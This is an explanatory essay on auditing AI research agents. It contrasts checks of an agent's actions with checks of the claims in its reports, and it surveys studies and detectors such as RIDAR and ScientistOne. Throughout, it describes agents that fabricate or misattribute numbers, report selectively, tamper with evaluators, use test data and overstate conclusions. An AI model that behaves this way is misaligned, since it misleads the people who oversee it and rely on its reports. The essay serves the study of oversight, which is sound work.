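# Auditing the claims, rather than the actions, of autonomous research agents

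## What a claim audit checks and what an action audit checks

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research task over many steps and writes up the result. It combines a large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, with tools such as a search engine and a code interpreter. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, it chooses at least some of its own next steps. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent when the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research.

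Some research agents mainly read. A deep research agent breaks an open question into smaller ones, searches, reads, revises its plan and repeats until it can write a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit among the companies that offer one. Other agents run experiments by writing code, training models or running statistical analyses, and describe the outcome in what often looks like a finished scientific paper. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) puts both kinds on one scale that runs from search tools through report writers to "full-stack" AI scientists. Some systems combine the two. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) runs its own analyses and can call a deep research agent as a tool, though it seldom did so in its tests.

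Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that human scientists who use these agents stay accountable for the research because the agents cannot bear moral responsibility. Pennock also raises an obligation to monitor and audit the agents. An overseer can do an action audit, which examines what the agent did during its run, or a claim audit, which checks whether the evidence supports what the agent wrote at the end, and the same run can pass one and fail the other.

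### What a run leaves behind

Suppose an agent is asked to compare a new training method, A, with a standard baseline, and writes in its report, "method A cuts error by 12% on average over three seeds". A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so three seeds means three repetitions with different random choices.

Besides the report, the run leaves artifacts (the code, the result tables and the log of each training run). It also leaves a trajectory, the full ordered record of the agent's reasoning text, tool calls, outputs and edits. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers and required a paper, code and execution logs every time. Trajectories can be long; one agent in that benchmark, Kimi K3, took a median of 4,409 recorded steps per submission. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in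 *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, would also keep the inputs (the instructions and tool settings the agent started from), because an auditor needs to know the rules to tell whether an action broke them.

A deep research agent leaves the same kinds of records, but most of its evidence is in the web pages and papers it cites.

### Claims, evidence and support

A claim is a statement in a report that can be true or false and that someone can check separately. The sentence about method A contains three claims: error fell, the average fall was 12%, and the average covers three seeds. A checker also needs details that the sentence omits, including which baseline and dataset the agent meant and whether "12%" describes a fall from 25% to 22% or from 25% to 13%.

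Evidence is whatever the claim rests on, such as a passage in a source or a result file. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test of whether evidence P supports a statement s, which is whether an ordinary listener would agree with "According to P, s". In the paper's example, an encyclopedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The statement "according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes even though the paragraph doesn't give his age, because the listener can work it out from the dates. Likewise, the three results support the 12% figure if they average to it, even if no file contains the number 12.

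In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) trace the numbers in agent-written papers. They note that research on attribution, which means linking a statement to an identified source that supports it, has assumed a small set of passages written for humans. An experiment folder can hold thousands of machine-written entries, many with the same value for different quantities. Finding the entry that a claim is about is then harder than judging whether the entry supports it.

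### Two audits of the same sentence

An action audit of the run on method A starts from the trajectory. It checks whether the agent ran the training code, whether it read the test data reserved for the final measurement while it was still tuning the method, and whether it edited the script that computes the error. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) names two of these violations. Train/test leakage is when the training procedure accesses the held-out data, and evaluator tampering is when the agent changes the scoring so that the reported number no longer reflects real performance.

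None of these questions depends on what the agent put in its report. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) logs every tool call, resource access, message and change of state through channels the agent cannot manipulate, and takes no evidence from the agent's own account. An action audit produces a list of incidents. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the auditor is a language model that must give the log position, the action, a direct quotation from the agent's reasoning and the relevant code for each finding. It then gives the whole run one verdict, Clean or Compromised.

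A claim audit starts from the sentence and traces it back to the evidence. The auditor finds the result files that give the 12% figure, then checks that they belong to method A and the right baseline, and that there are three of them with three different seeds. The audit produces a verdict on each claim and a pointer to the evidence behind it. ReAgent, the system in *Beyond the Text* (2026), audits agent-written papers in a similar way. It uses a paper's claims to guide a search through the code, runs code to gather more evidence, and then judges whether the paper and code agree.

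The two audits overlap where a report describes what the agent did. For example, the claim that an experiment was run "over three seeds" can only be checked against a record of the agent's actions. For other claims, even a complete record of actions is not enough. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that logs show what code ran and what it produced but don't link particular results to particular conclusions, so someone has to rebuild those links by hand.

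### Clean runs with bad claims, and the reverse

Here are four histories that could lie behind the sentence about method A.

| What happened in the run | Actions | The 12% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three proper runs cut error by 11%, 12% and 13% | Permitted | Supported |
| Three proper runs cut error by 4% on average, and the agent copied 12% from a table about another method | Permitted | Unsupported |
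| Three proper runs average 12%, on a server the agent had orders not to use | Forbidden | Supported |
| The agent trained on the test data, and three runs then average 12% | Forbidden | Matches the files, but the files are no longer evidence about new data |

Real systems can take permitted actions and still make unsupported claims. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They checked the systems' actions by testing whether either one peeked at the test data, and neither did. But both sometimes generated synthetic datasets or used only a sample of the available data without disclosing this in the papers they wrote, which can inflate the reported performance.

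Rasheed and colleagues recount a starker case, from an outside evaluation of the original AI Scientist. The agent's task was to make neural network training more efficient while keeping accuracy. It wrote a new training schedule, ran the benchmarks and got higher accuracy, but with 23% more computation and 18% more running time. The manuscript still presented this as improved training efficiency. Their account contains no forbidden step for an action audit to find. Agents may often misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logged runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model or to improve a chip design. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16% in the training task and 29% in the chip task beat the run's best so far.

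An agent that takes a forbidden action but makes a supported claim is easier to picture in software. Kirgis and colleagues mention that an agent can fix a bug with a patch copied from the project's version history. If the tests pass, the claim that the bug is gone is supported, and only an action audit would detect the violation. Whether a claim is supported depends on its wording. Kirgis and colleagues also list agents that reproduced figures by reading existing text files when they should have run the scripts. The figures may well be right, but the claim "we re-ran the analysis and obtained these figures" would be false.

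Training on the test data is a matter for both audits, because it breaks a rule and spoils the evidence. Lee and colleagues put both kinds of violation in one integrity check. Judges flagged 23 of the 135 submissions for using held-out data in development. They found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, and numbers in the paper that contradicted the evidence in 85. A submission could have more than one of these problems, but an auditor looking only for leaked test data would have missed most of the violations on this benchmark.

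### Four ways for the 12% to go wrong

Fabrication means reporting a source, experiment or number that never existed. For example, an agent might run one seed, or none, and report three. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 of their 135 submissions. A deep research agent might instead cite a paper that doesn't exist.

In misattribution, the agent reports a real number or finding as the result of the wrong experiment, metric, run or source. For example, a reported 12% may appear in the folder but belong to a different method, or only to the best single seed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who argue for separating misattribution from fabrication, found that most of the unsupported numbers in their sample were real but misattributed. Searching the folder for "12%" can expose an invented figure but won't catch a misattributed one, so the auditor has to check which run produced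 the number.

Selective reporting means reporting favourable results and leaving out unfavourable ones from the same work. Suppose an agent tests a method with ten random seeds, finds that it cuts error by 2% on average, and reports only the best three runs. The reported results are accurate, but they will lead readers to think the method works better than it does. A claim audit will miss this if the auditor checks only the files for those three runs, but can catch it if the auditor also checks the other seven.

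Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, illustrate the same problem with a study of the minimum wage. An agent looks at the data, sees a larger effect on teenagers than on adults, and reports the test for teenagers. Even if it describes the test accurately and computes it correctly, the usual 5% false-alarm rate is no longer guaranteed, because the agent used the same data to choose the test and to run it. When the researchers gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported a statistically significant one between 54% and 98% of the time.

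In motivated reasoning, the reasoner starts from the conclusion it is rewarded for or asked to find and fits the argument to it. This can happen even when the report omits nothing. Suppose the three seeds cut error by 31%, cut it by 6% and raised it by 1%. The average cut is indeed 12%. The agent, told to show that method A works, lists all three results, calls the last a glitch and concludes that method A "reliably" cuts error. If it had been told to show that the method fails, it might have called the 31% result the glitch.

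That comparison is close to how researchers test for the failure. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, give a language model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, and count the reasoning as motivated when the answer moves to the hinted option. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, did something similar with whole analyses, in which agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When one agent, Claude Code, was told to look for findings in favour of the hypothesis, its "supported" verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. A check of the numbers alone would have found nothing wrong, because the agent had mostly dropped the rule that turns estimates into a verdict (for example, that four of six must be negative and significant).

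### Supported, true, and good science

Support is a relation between a claim and its evidence, so a supported claim can still be false. Three seeds may all have been lucky, or the test labels may contain errors. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave the quality of the source to other checks. An unsupported claim can also be true. If an agent invents the 12% figure and someone later runs the experiment and gets 12%, the claim was true, but rejecting it in a claim audit would still have been correct.

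Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show that a claim can have a defensible analysis behind it and still be false. They gave agents the same data and the same question, but opposite prior beliefs. When asked how immigration affects support for the welfare state, agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report a positive effect and agents with an anti-immigration belief a negative one. Across four questions, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers worked from summaries of the methods, so they could not have caught a misplaced number. But even if every number was correct and each conclusion rested on a defensible analysis, the opposing conclusions could hardly all be right.

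Good science also requires a worthwhile question, a fair baseline and an experiment that could have come out the other way. Lee and colleagues grade this separately from integrity, against conditions set by a scientist who worked on the original paper. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check, including 11 of the 15 from GPT-6 Astra, the most honest agent. None of the 135 met all of the scientist's conditions for success. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say their own checker has the same limit, because a certified number has support in the recorded files but the experiment behind it may still be unsound.

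### Cheap to write, slow to trace

In the study by Miao and colleagues, an analysis took an agent about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The use of agents is also spreading. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

Checking an agent's claims has not become easier as quickly as producing them. The outside evaluators who found that The AI Scientist's claimed efficiency gain was a loss spent hours rereading code and logs to work out what the agent had done, and Rasheed and colleagues compare that effort to doing the research itself. They hold that an agent is auditable only if verifying its claims takes far less effort than producing them, and propose four measurable properties to that end. Automated judges reduce the effort. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the 135 submissions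 took about 1,943 hours to generate and 63 hours to grade, or under half an hour of grading each. The grading figure counts only machine time and assumes that the judge's verdicts need no checking.

A wrong conclusion can do more harm when the research is about AI safety itself. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme in which agents do the research meant to show that the next AI system is safe. It argues that the resulting assessment could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent sabotages anything, in which case an action audit built to find sabotage would find nothing. A claim audit might do better if the auditor has records to trace. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 systems they examined release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. For most of these systems, an outsider who doubted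 a figure like the 12% could read the code but would have no record of the runs that produced it.

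## Deciding whether the auditor sees the report, the files or the whole run

If a report contains the sentence "method A cuts error by 12% on average over three seeds", an auditor who has only the report can look up its citations, redo the arithmetic on any numbers it prints, and notice when the conclusion goes further than the tables. With the files, the auditor can also open the three result tables, read the code that produced them and run it again. With the trajectory of the whole run, the auditor can also see the order of events, and might find that the agent ran ten seeds and deleted the files of seven, or that it settled on three seeds only after seeing which three looked best.

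More material takes longer to read, and an outside auditor can get it only if whoever ran the agent shares it. Academic peer reviewers mostly work from the paper, sometimes with code. Luo and colleagues point out that AI reviewing systems also usually work from the paper alone.

An auditor that sees only the report can miss flawed results. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the original AI Scientist on energy-efficient recommender systems (programs that predict what a user will like, such as films). Seven of 12 research ideas led to a manuscript, and four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The system's own reviewer works on text extracted from the PDF and can't interpret figures or tables. It recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts, often because they used a single small dataset, but it overlooked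 the flawed results. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so a rejection from it carried little information.

The system ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model would probably review much better. An expert can also learn a lot from the paper alone. One manuscript tested e-fold cross-validation, a less compute-intensive variant of a standard method for estimating a model's accuracy by splitting the data several times. The variant appeared to beat the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the variant can only save energy, so an expert could have known from the paper that something was wrong. The code showed that the system had left the setting at 2 throughout instead of trying four settings as planned, and had never re-run the standard method for comparison.

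### Audits that stop at the files

*ScientistOne* (2026) runs four independent checks on a finished paper, its code and its references. The first compares the reported score with the evaluator's, allowing for noise. The second has language models read the code for broken task rules, such as hard-coded answers to known test cases, and takes a majority vote over several runs. In the third, a model compares the method section with the code, accepting simplifications and failing the paper only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm. The fourth checks the bibliography. None of these checks needs a trajectory, so the audit works on any system that provides a paper, code and references. The files can also be used to audit actions, since hard-coding answers is a forbidden action.

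ReAgent, the auditor in *Beyond the Text*, also runs the code, but it judges each repository as a whole. Its developers leave auditing single claims for future work.

People can also do this kind of audit. In 282 reviews reported in *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, reviewers compared every claim in the system's papers with the code, logs and raw outputs. The most common problems were flaws in experimental design. The most serious were mismatches between paper and code, untraceable numbers and nonexistent references, and *FARS* argues that a review of the text alone would miss them. That seems right for the mismatches and the numbers, but searching for a reference's title is usually enough to show that it doesn't exist.

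### What an action log leaves out

Extra material helps a claim auditor only if it contains what the auditor needs. Rasheed and colleagues argue that an ordinary record of a run does not. Tools such as MLflow and the provenance standard W3C PROV record which data, code and software produced an output. Agent logs add searches, retrieved papers and executed code. None of these records links results to conclusions or stores the reasoning that led from one to the other.

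Rasheed and colleagues think an auditor can't recover the agent's reasoning after the run. The reasoning took place inside the language model while it generated text, and running the agent again won't recover it, because the model may choose differently. An auditor with a complete log therefore knows what ran and what came out, but not why the agent took the outcome as support for its conclusion.

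This argument seems to confuse what led the agent to its conclusion with whether the results support that conclusion. An auditor checking a claim mainly needs to know whether the results support it. If the three result files average 4%, they don't support the 12% claim, whatever went on inside the model. A log that contains the results is enough to establish that, although finding the right results in it may take a long time. I think that difficulty is the part of the argument that is correct.

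The agent's reasons matter for detecting motivated reasoning. A trajectory is more useful for this than an execution log alone because it includes the reasoning text the agent wrote as it worked. That text may not reflect what produced the answer, but it can contain a doubt or an admission that the report omits.

### The "efficient" training method, traced to its source

The main example in Rasheed and colleagues is the AI Scientist's "efficient" training method, which they say used 23% more computation and took 18% longer to run. They cite the evaluation by Beel and colleagues, but it describes a milder case. Prediction error fell, training time went from 116 to 115 seconds, and memory use rose. The manuscript presented this as an energy-efficient algorithm. Beel and colleagues object that the manuscript never discussed whether the one-second gain was significant, what the extra memory use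 implied, or why an algorithm designed to save energy should also predict better.

Their abstract describes the experiment as "consuming more computational resources", but neither percentage appears in their February 2025 manuscript. The system was working on a small recommendation algorithm that runs on an ordinary processor, not training the neural network described in the retelling. An auditor who opened the cited source would have flagged both percentages as unsupported.

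Rasheed and colleagues say this failure took hours to reconstruct, but the evaluation gives no figure for that time either. It reports about ten hours, across all seven manuscripts, for thinking up initial ideas, reviewing outputs and refining results. It estimates that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to produce a single paper of that quality.

Rasheed and colleagues' account of the e-fold experiment also differs from the original evidence. The mistake was probably in the code from the start, because Beel and colleagues found that the script grew by 818 characters in the first iteration and by none in the next four. Rasheed and colleagues instead attribute the mistake to forgetting, saying that later revisions of the code left out several settings named in the plan.

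The efficiency claim was badly supported in either version, so the general argument still holds, but the case is weaker evidence that logs fail. Anyone with the two training times and the memory figures could see that they don't establish energy efficiency, without knowing how the model reasoned. Beel and colleagues found that the system's coding assistant often didn't document its changes. They want more logging, with AI-generated studies including prompts, intermediate code changes and abandoned runs so that readers can trace errors.

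### Paper alone against paper, logs and code

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. They first looked for four pitfalls in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and post-hoc selection (picking which result to report by its test score). To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects a string of coloured shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

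In the test of benchmark choice, each system had to pick four of 20 datasets with meaningless names. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Easy datasets made up 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when it could see the best previous scores, and 18.0% when it couldn't.

To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% of the test labels, so a method without leakage should not score much above 80%. Both systems passed, apart from the undisclosed sampling and synthetic data, which let The AI Scientist v2 report 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In the metric test, the researchers offered two equally valid measures and added noise that made one look worse. They found no sign that either system picked the one that looked better. However, the order of the measures affected Agent Laboratory's choice, and The AI Scientist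 v2 often substituted measures of its own.

Post-hoc selection was the clearest failure. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both use an internal scoring step to choose which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues gave this step five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1%. A paper that reports only the chosen experiment may not mention the other four.

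The researchers then built an auditor from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and assembled 200 projects for each pitfall, half of which contained the pitfall. The auditor gave a yes-or-no answer for each project twice, once from the task description and the paper, and once with the logs and code as well. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. In each cell below, the figure before the arrow is for the paper alone, and the figure after it is for the paper, logs and code.

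| Pitfall | Accuracy | Share of real cases caught | False alarms among clean projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark choice | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

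An auditor that saw only the paper did about as well as chance. The study's design may partly explain this. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the real projects, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they describe changing the code and then the logs to match, but mention no change to the paper. If the papers were unchanged, nothing in them could have revealed the planted leak. Real leakage, by contrast, tends to raise scores, which a suspicious reader might notice.

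The printed prompt for post-hoc selection explains theZpractice at length but then asks whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, the figures may understate how well it can detect post-hoc selection.

Even with access to all the records, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30% of clean projects. If one project in ten had a given pitfall, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags for it would be correct. Luo and colleagues write that logs help and that code helps further, but their comparison can't separate the two effects because their table has no condition with logs alone or code alone.

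Both agents date from 2025, and the auditor was a preview model from May of that year. Current agents may fail less often or in different ways, and a current auditor would probably make better use of the same records, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The advantage of having the records should last longer, since even a perfect auditor can't recover discarded experiments from a paper that doesn't mention them.

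This counts against the view that logs are of little use to an auditor, but it does not rule out a narrower version of Rasheed and colleagues' argument. All four pitfalls concern how the agent ran and selected its experiments, which logs record well. The test did not cover an agent that runs a sound experiment and then draws too strong a conclusion from it.

### An audit of the whole trajectory

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) look for both kinds of failure in newer agents. Their detector reads a finished run from beginning to end and reports 14 types of "research integrity violations". They drafted the list of types from their own experience with agents, and 17 AI researchers helped refine it while annotating real runs.

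| Stage | Type | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Novelty gaming | Presenting known methods or conclusions as original |
| Idea | Novelty verification evasion | Claiming to be first without a targeted search, or without reading the closest prior work |
| Literature | Citation fabrication | Citing a nonexistent paper, or a real one with wrong details |
| Literature | Citation misrepresentation | Citing a real source for something it doesn't support |
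| Experiment | Constraint violation | Breaking an explicit limit on data, tools, time or method |
| Experiment | Result fabrication | Reporting a result or experiment that no execution produced |
| Experiment | Selective reporting | Leaving out completed unfavourable results |
| Experiment | Experiment design gaming | Setting up a test in advance so that it favours the conclusion |
| Experiment | Outcome-dependent design change | Changing the design, or the record of it, after seeing results, to favour the outcome |
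| Experiment | Test-case exploitation | Letting evaluation data shape the method |
| Experiment | Evaluator gaming | Raising the score through a quirk of a fixed evaluator |
| Experiment | Evaluator tampering | Altering the evaluator without disclosure and using its score |
| Writing | Scientific reporting manipulation | Describing real work in a way the records contradict |
| Writing | Contribution inflation | Overstating a result's scope or certainty, or hiding an important limitation |

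Some of the names sound worse than the definitions. A wrong publication year counts as citation fabrication. Scientific reporting manipulation requires no intent to deceive, and it includes misattribution, where the agent reports a real number for the wrong run. The boundaries between types depend on the records. If the agent describes an experiment that left no trace of running, that is result fabrication. If the records contradict the description, it is reporting manipulation. If they neither support nor contradict it, it is contribution inflation.

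The detector consists of two agents, an analyzer and a verifier, and a layer of ordinary code that enforces rules. It works as follows:

1. The analyzer, which runs on the model GLM-5.3, reads the trajectory segment by segment. It notes the task's goals, its constraints and every result, with line numbers.
2. In each segment it picks out experiments, plans, claims and uses of sources, and puts the relevant ones of 22 questions to each. Did evaluation data shape the method? Is each number the quantity its label names, from the same metric and run? Did the agent read the source itself, or only a snippet? In the final report the analyzer goes sentence by sentence.
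3. Every suspected violation becomes a proposal with evidence. The analyzer may search the web and recompute figures from the trajectory, but it may not run the project's code.
4. The verifier, which runs on GPT-5.6-Sol, looks up the evidence independently and accepts or challenges the proposal. The researchers chose a different model because language models tend to favour their own output. The verifier also splits a proposal into separate acts and gives each one a type.
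5. Once the analyzer has finished, the verifier reads the whole trajectory for anything missed, up to three times. A finding counts only if both agents agree on it.

Throughout, the rule checks stop the analyzer from skipping a segment or a question. They confirm that the cited lines exist and that numbers match, and they prevent the audit from ending until the agents have settled every candidate.

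To test the detector, the 17 researchers annotated 60 runs, which averaged about 800 steps. The detector's precision, the share of its findings that matched a violation the annotators had marked, was 87.1%. Its recall, the share of marked violations that it found, was 83.3%. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, was 85.2%. Another language model decided which findings and annotations matched, so these figures also depend on its judgement.

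Without the final search for omissions, recall was only 38.9%, at a precision of 93.2%. In a test with a different verifier model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the verifier found only 23.2% of the violations when it worked without the analyzer. An auditor that reads a long run only once, even segment by segment, seems to miss many violations.

### What RIDAR found, and how much of it is wrong

Siow and colleagues then ran the detector on 300 new runs, from six combinations of model and agent software that each attempted 50 tasks. It reported 3,964 findings, with at least one in 299 of the 300 runs. Full research projects averaged 17.6 findings each, compared with 7.2 for tasks from MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and 6.0 for mathematical optimisation tasks.

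Scientific reporting manipulation accounted for 1,541 findings and contribution inflation for 741, together 57.6% of the total. The verifier's instructions limit these two types to faults that exist only in the written report. If the agent did something wrong during the research and then repeated it in the report, the verifier records the finding under the research stage. An action audit that compared tool calls with a list of rules and never read the report would therefore miss more than half of the findings.

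In one run, an agent built a combination of image classifiers and tested how stable its selection was by repeating it on 40 resamples of the data. One model appeared in 38 of 40 selections, another in 25 and a third in 22. The agent later added a fourth model without repeating the test. It still reported that the selection was validated and that the core models appeared in more than 90% of resamples. In another run, an agent noticed that it had never measured a rival method's efficiency and deleted the figure it had entered, but still called its own method "the most cache-efficient among parallel decoders".

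If the precision of 87.12% carries over from the annotated runs, the expected number of false findings among the 3,964 is about 511 (3,964 × (1 − 0.8712)), or 1.7 per run, which leaves about 3,450 correct ones. At the measured recall, the detector would also have missed very roughly 700 violations, so 3,964 may be an undercount.

These estimates are loose. The annotated runs used other tasks and only two of the six models, and a finding counts as false if the annotators didn't mark it, though they may sometimes have missed a real violation. The breakdown by type is less certain than the total, because precision drops to 73.4% when a finding must also match the annotators' type. The 57.6% is best read as probably somewhere over half. The claim that nearly all runs contain some violation is safer, at least for runs with many findings, because such a run would be clean only if every finding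 were false.

The rates of forbidden actions need a separate caution because the setup left room for violations. To make violations visible, the researchers left the held-out test answers where agents could read them, told the agents not to use them for developing methods, and didn't enforce the time limits. Test-case exploitation or evaluator gaming appeared in 88% of the MLE-Bench runs. A locked-down environment would presumably prevent many of these violations, but it wouldn't stop agents from overstating their conclusions. Siow and colleagues also built a version that gives agents feedback while they are still working.

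### Which failures show at each level

Neither study isolates what a trajectory adds to the files, because Luo and colleagues supplied logs and code together and RIDAR always had the full run. The definitions suggest that a trajectory can also show when the agent changed its plan, what it deleted and whether it opened a source. An auditor can check most numerical claims with the files alone, so it seems sensible to start with the report and its files, and to open the trajectory when a claim depends on the order of events or on what the agent left out.

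The table below is a judgement based on these studies, and it assumes that the records are complete and honest.

| Failure | Report alone | Report and files | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | Shows after a search | Same | Same |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Shows if the auditor opens the source | Same | Also shows whether the agent opened it |
| Conclusion stronger than the reported results | Shows | Shows | Also shows doubts the agent wrote down and left out |
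| Invented number or experiment | Only if the report contradicts itself | Usually shows | Shows |
| Real number from the wrong run | Seldom shows | Shows if the auditor traces the number to its run; Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking whether the value appears accepts almost all such numbers | Same |
| Method that differs from the code | Seldom shows | Shows | Shows |
| Omitted unfavourable runs | Doesn't show | Only if the agent kept the files | Shows |
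| Test data used during development | At most an implausible score | Shows if the code reveals it | Shows |
| Plan changed after seeing results | Doesn't show | Seldom shows | Shows |
| Broken rule on tools, time or servers | Doesn't show | Sometimes shows | Shows |
| **Cost** | Reading time and looking up sources; no special access | Access to code and results; under half an hour of machine time per submission in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues | Access to the full record; up to four complete readings per run in RIDAR, with no published cost in time or money |

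## Splitting a report into claims and choosing which to check

Once auditors have the report and its files, they need a list of claims to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that one deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that a single difficult one can take an expert hours. Few auditors can check everything. How they split sentences into claims and which claims they pick can change the verdict on a report, even if every check is correct.

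### From sentences to claims

The usual approach goes back to FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies written by language models. It breaks a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information, and reports the share that are supported. VeriScore, a 2024 variant, extracts only claims that someone could verify. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares the two on a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet. FActScore produced eight claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which means little on its own. VeriScore produced five clearer claims but dropped the last sentence, about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

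Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a more careful method, Claimify. A language model takes each sentence with its surrounding text and goes through three steps:

1. It discards sentences with nothing to verify and cuts the opinions out of mixed ones.
2. It looks for ambiguity. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that each company did both or that each did one. If readers of the context would probably not agree on a meaning, Claimify sets the sentence aside.
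3. It splits the rest into claims that make sense alone and puts restored context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show which words the extractor added.

Leaving context out of an extracted claim can reverse the verdict on it. Suppose a report says that John Smith went on a podcast about electric cars and defended government regulation, and the extractor keeps only "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and reject a claim the report never made.

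Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot. SAFE and DnD are two other methods from 2024.

| Extractor | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 3.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 73.8% |
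| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 80.5% |

Claimify's developers designed these tests, and every method ran on GPT-4o, so the ranking may not hold today. The nearly fourfold spread in claim counts is probably more lasting, because it comes largely from what each method counts as a claim.

Missing a claim matters more to an auditor than wording it badly, because a missed claim never gets checked. In *Peerify* (2026), which extracts claims from peer reviews, the small model chosen for the task had a precision of 0.889 but an F1 of only 0.707, which implies that it found about 60% of the claims. Wording errors seem to do less damage. *VetScore* (2026) manually checked 120 split passages from answers to veterinary questions and found problems in 11, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved "it", but correcting them barely changed the overall score.

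An auditor should also keep the sentences that Claimify sets aside and list them as too vague to check. Otherwise an agent could improve its score by writing vaguely.

### One sentence, four scores

Suppose the report on method A contains this sentence: "Encouragingly, it cut error by 12% on average over three seeds and trained faster than the baseline, which struggles with long documents." The sentence ends with a citation to an earlier paper, P.

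The auditor drops "encouragingly" because it is an opinion, and replaces "it" with "method A". The report uses two baselines, but the previous sentence shows that this sentence refers to the standard one. That leaves five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Method A had lower error than the standard baseline | Result files | Supported |
| The average cut was 12% | Result files | Supported |
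| The average covers three seeds | Result files | Supported |
| Method A trained faster than the standard baseline | Training logs | Unsupported, because it took longer |
| The standard baseline struggles with long documents | Paper P | Supported |

The support score, the share of claims that are supported, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the auditor treats the whole sentence as one claim, the score is 0%. If the auditor keeps the three claims about error together, the score is 2 out of 3, or 67%. An auditor who splits further might add "method A was trained", "a standard baseline exists" and "the baseline can process documents", which raises the score to 7 out of 8, or 88%. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no clear endpoint, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California also yields the claim "California exists".

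So a support score is hard to interpret without knowing the splitting rule, and two agents' scores are comparable only if their reports were split by the same rule. Counting unsupported claims instead doesn't fully solve this. The count is one under all four splits here, but if the agent had never trained method A, that single lie would make the first four claims in the table fail.

The score also depends on how much text each citation is assumed to support. *RefVerifier* (2026) splits a sentence with several citations and matches each citation only to the part it is attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because language models often cite that way. In the example, paper P supports the claim about long documents, but a checker that applied P to the whole sentence would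 reject the other four claims, even though the result files support three of them. *ScientistOne* reduces the guesswork by having the writing agent tag each claim with a log line, another recorded result, a citation or the word "unsourced".

### When splitting helps the checker

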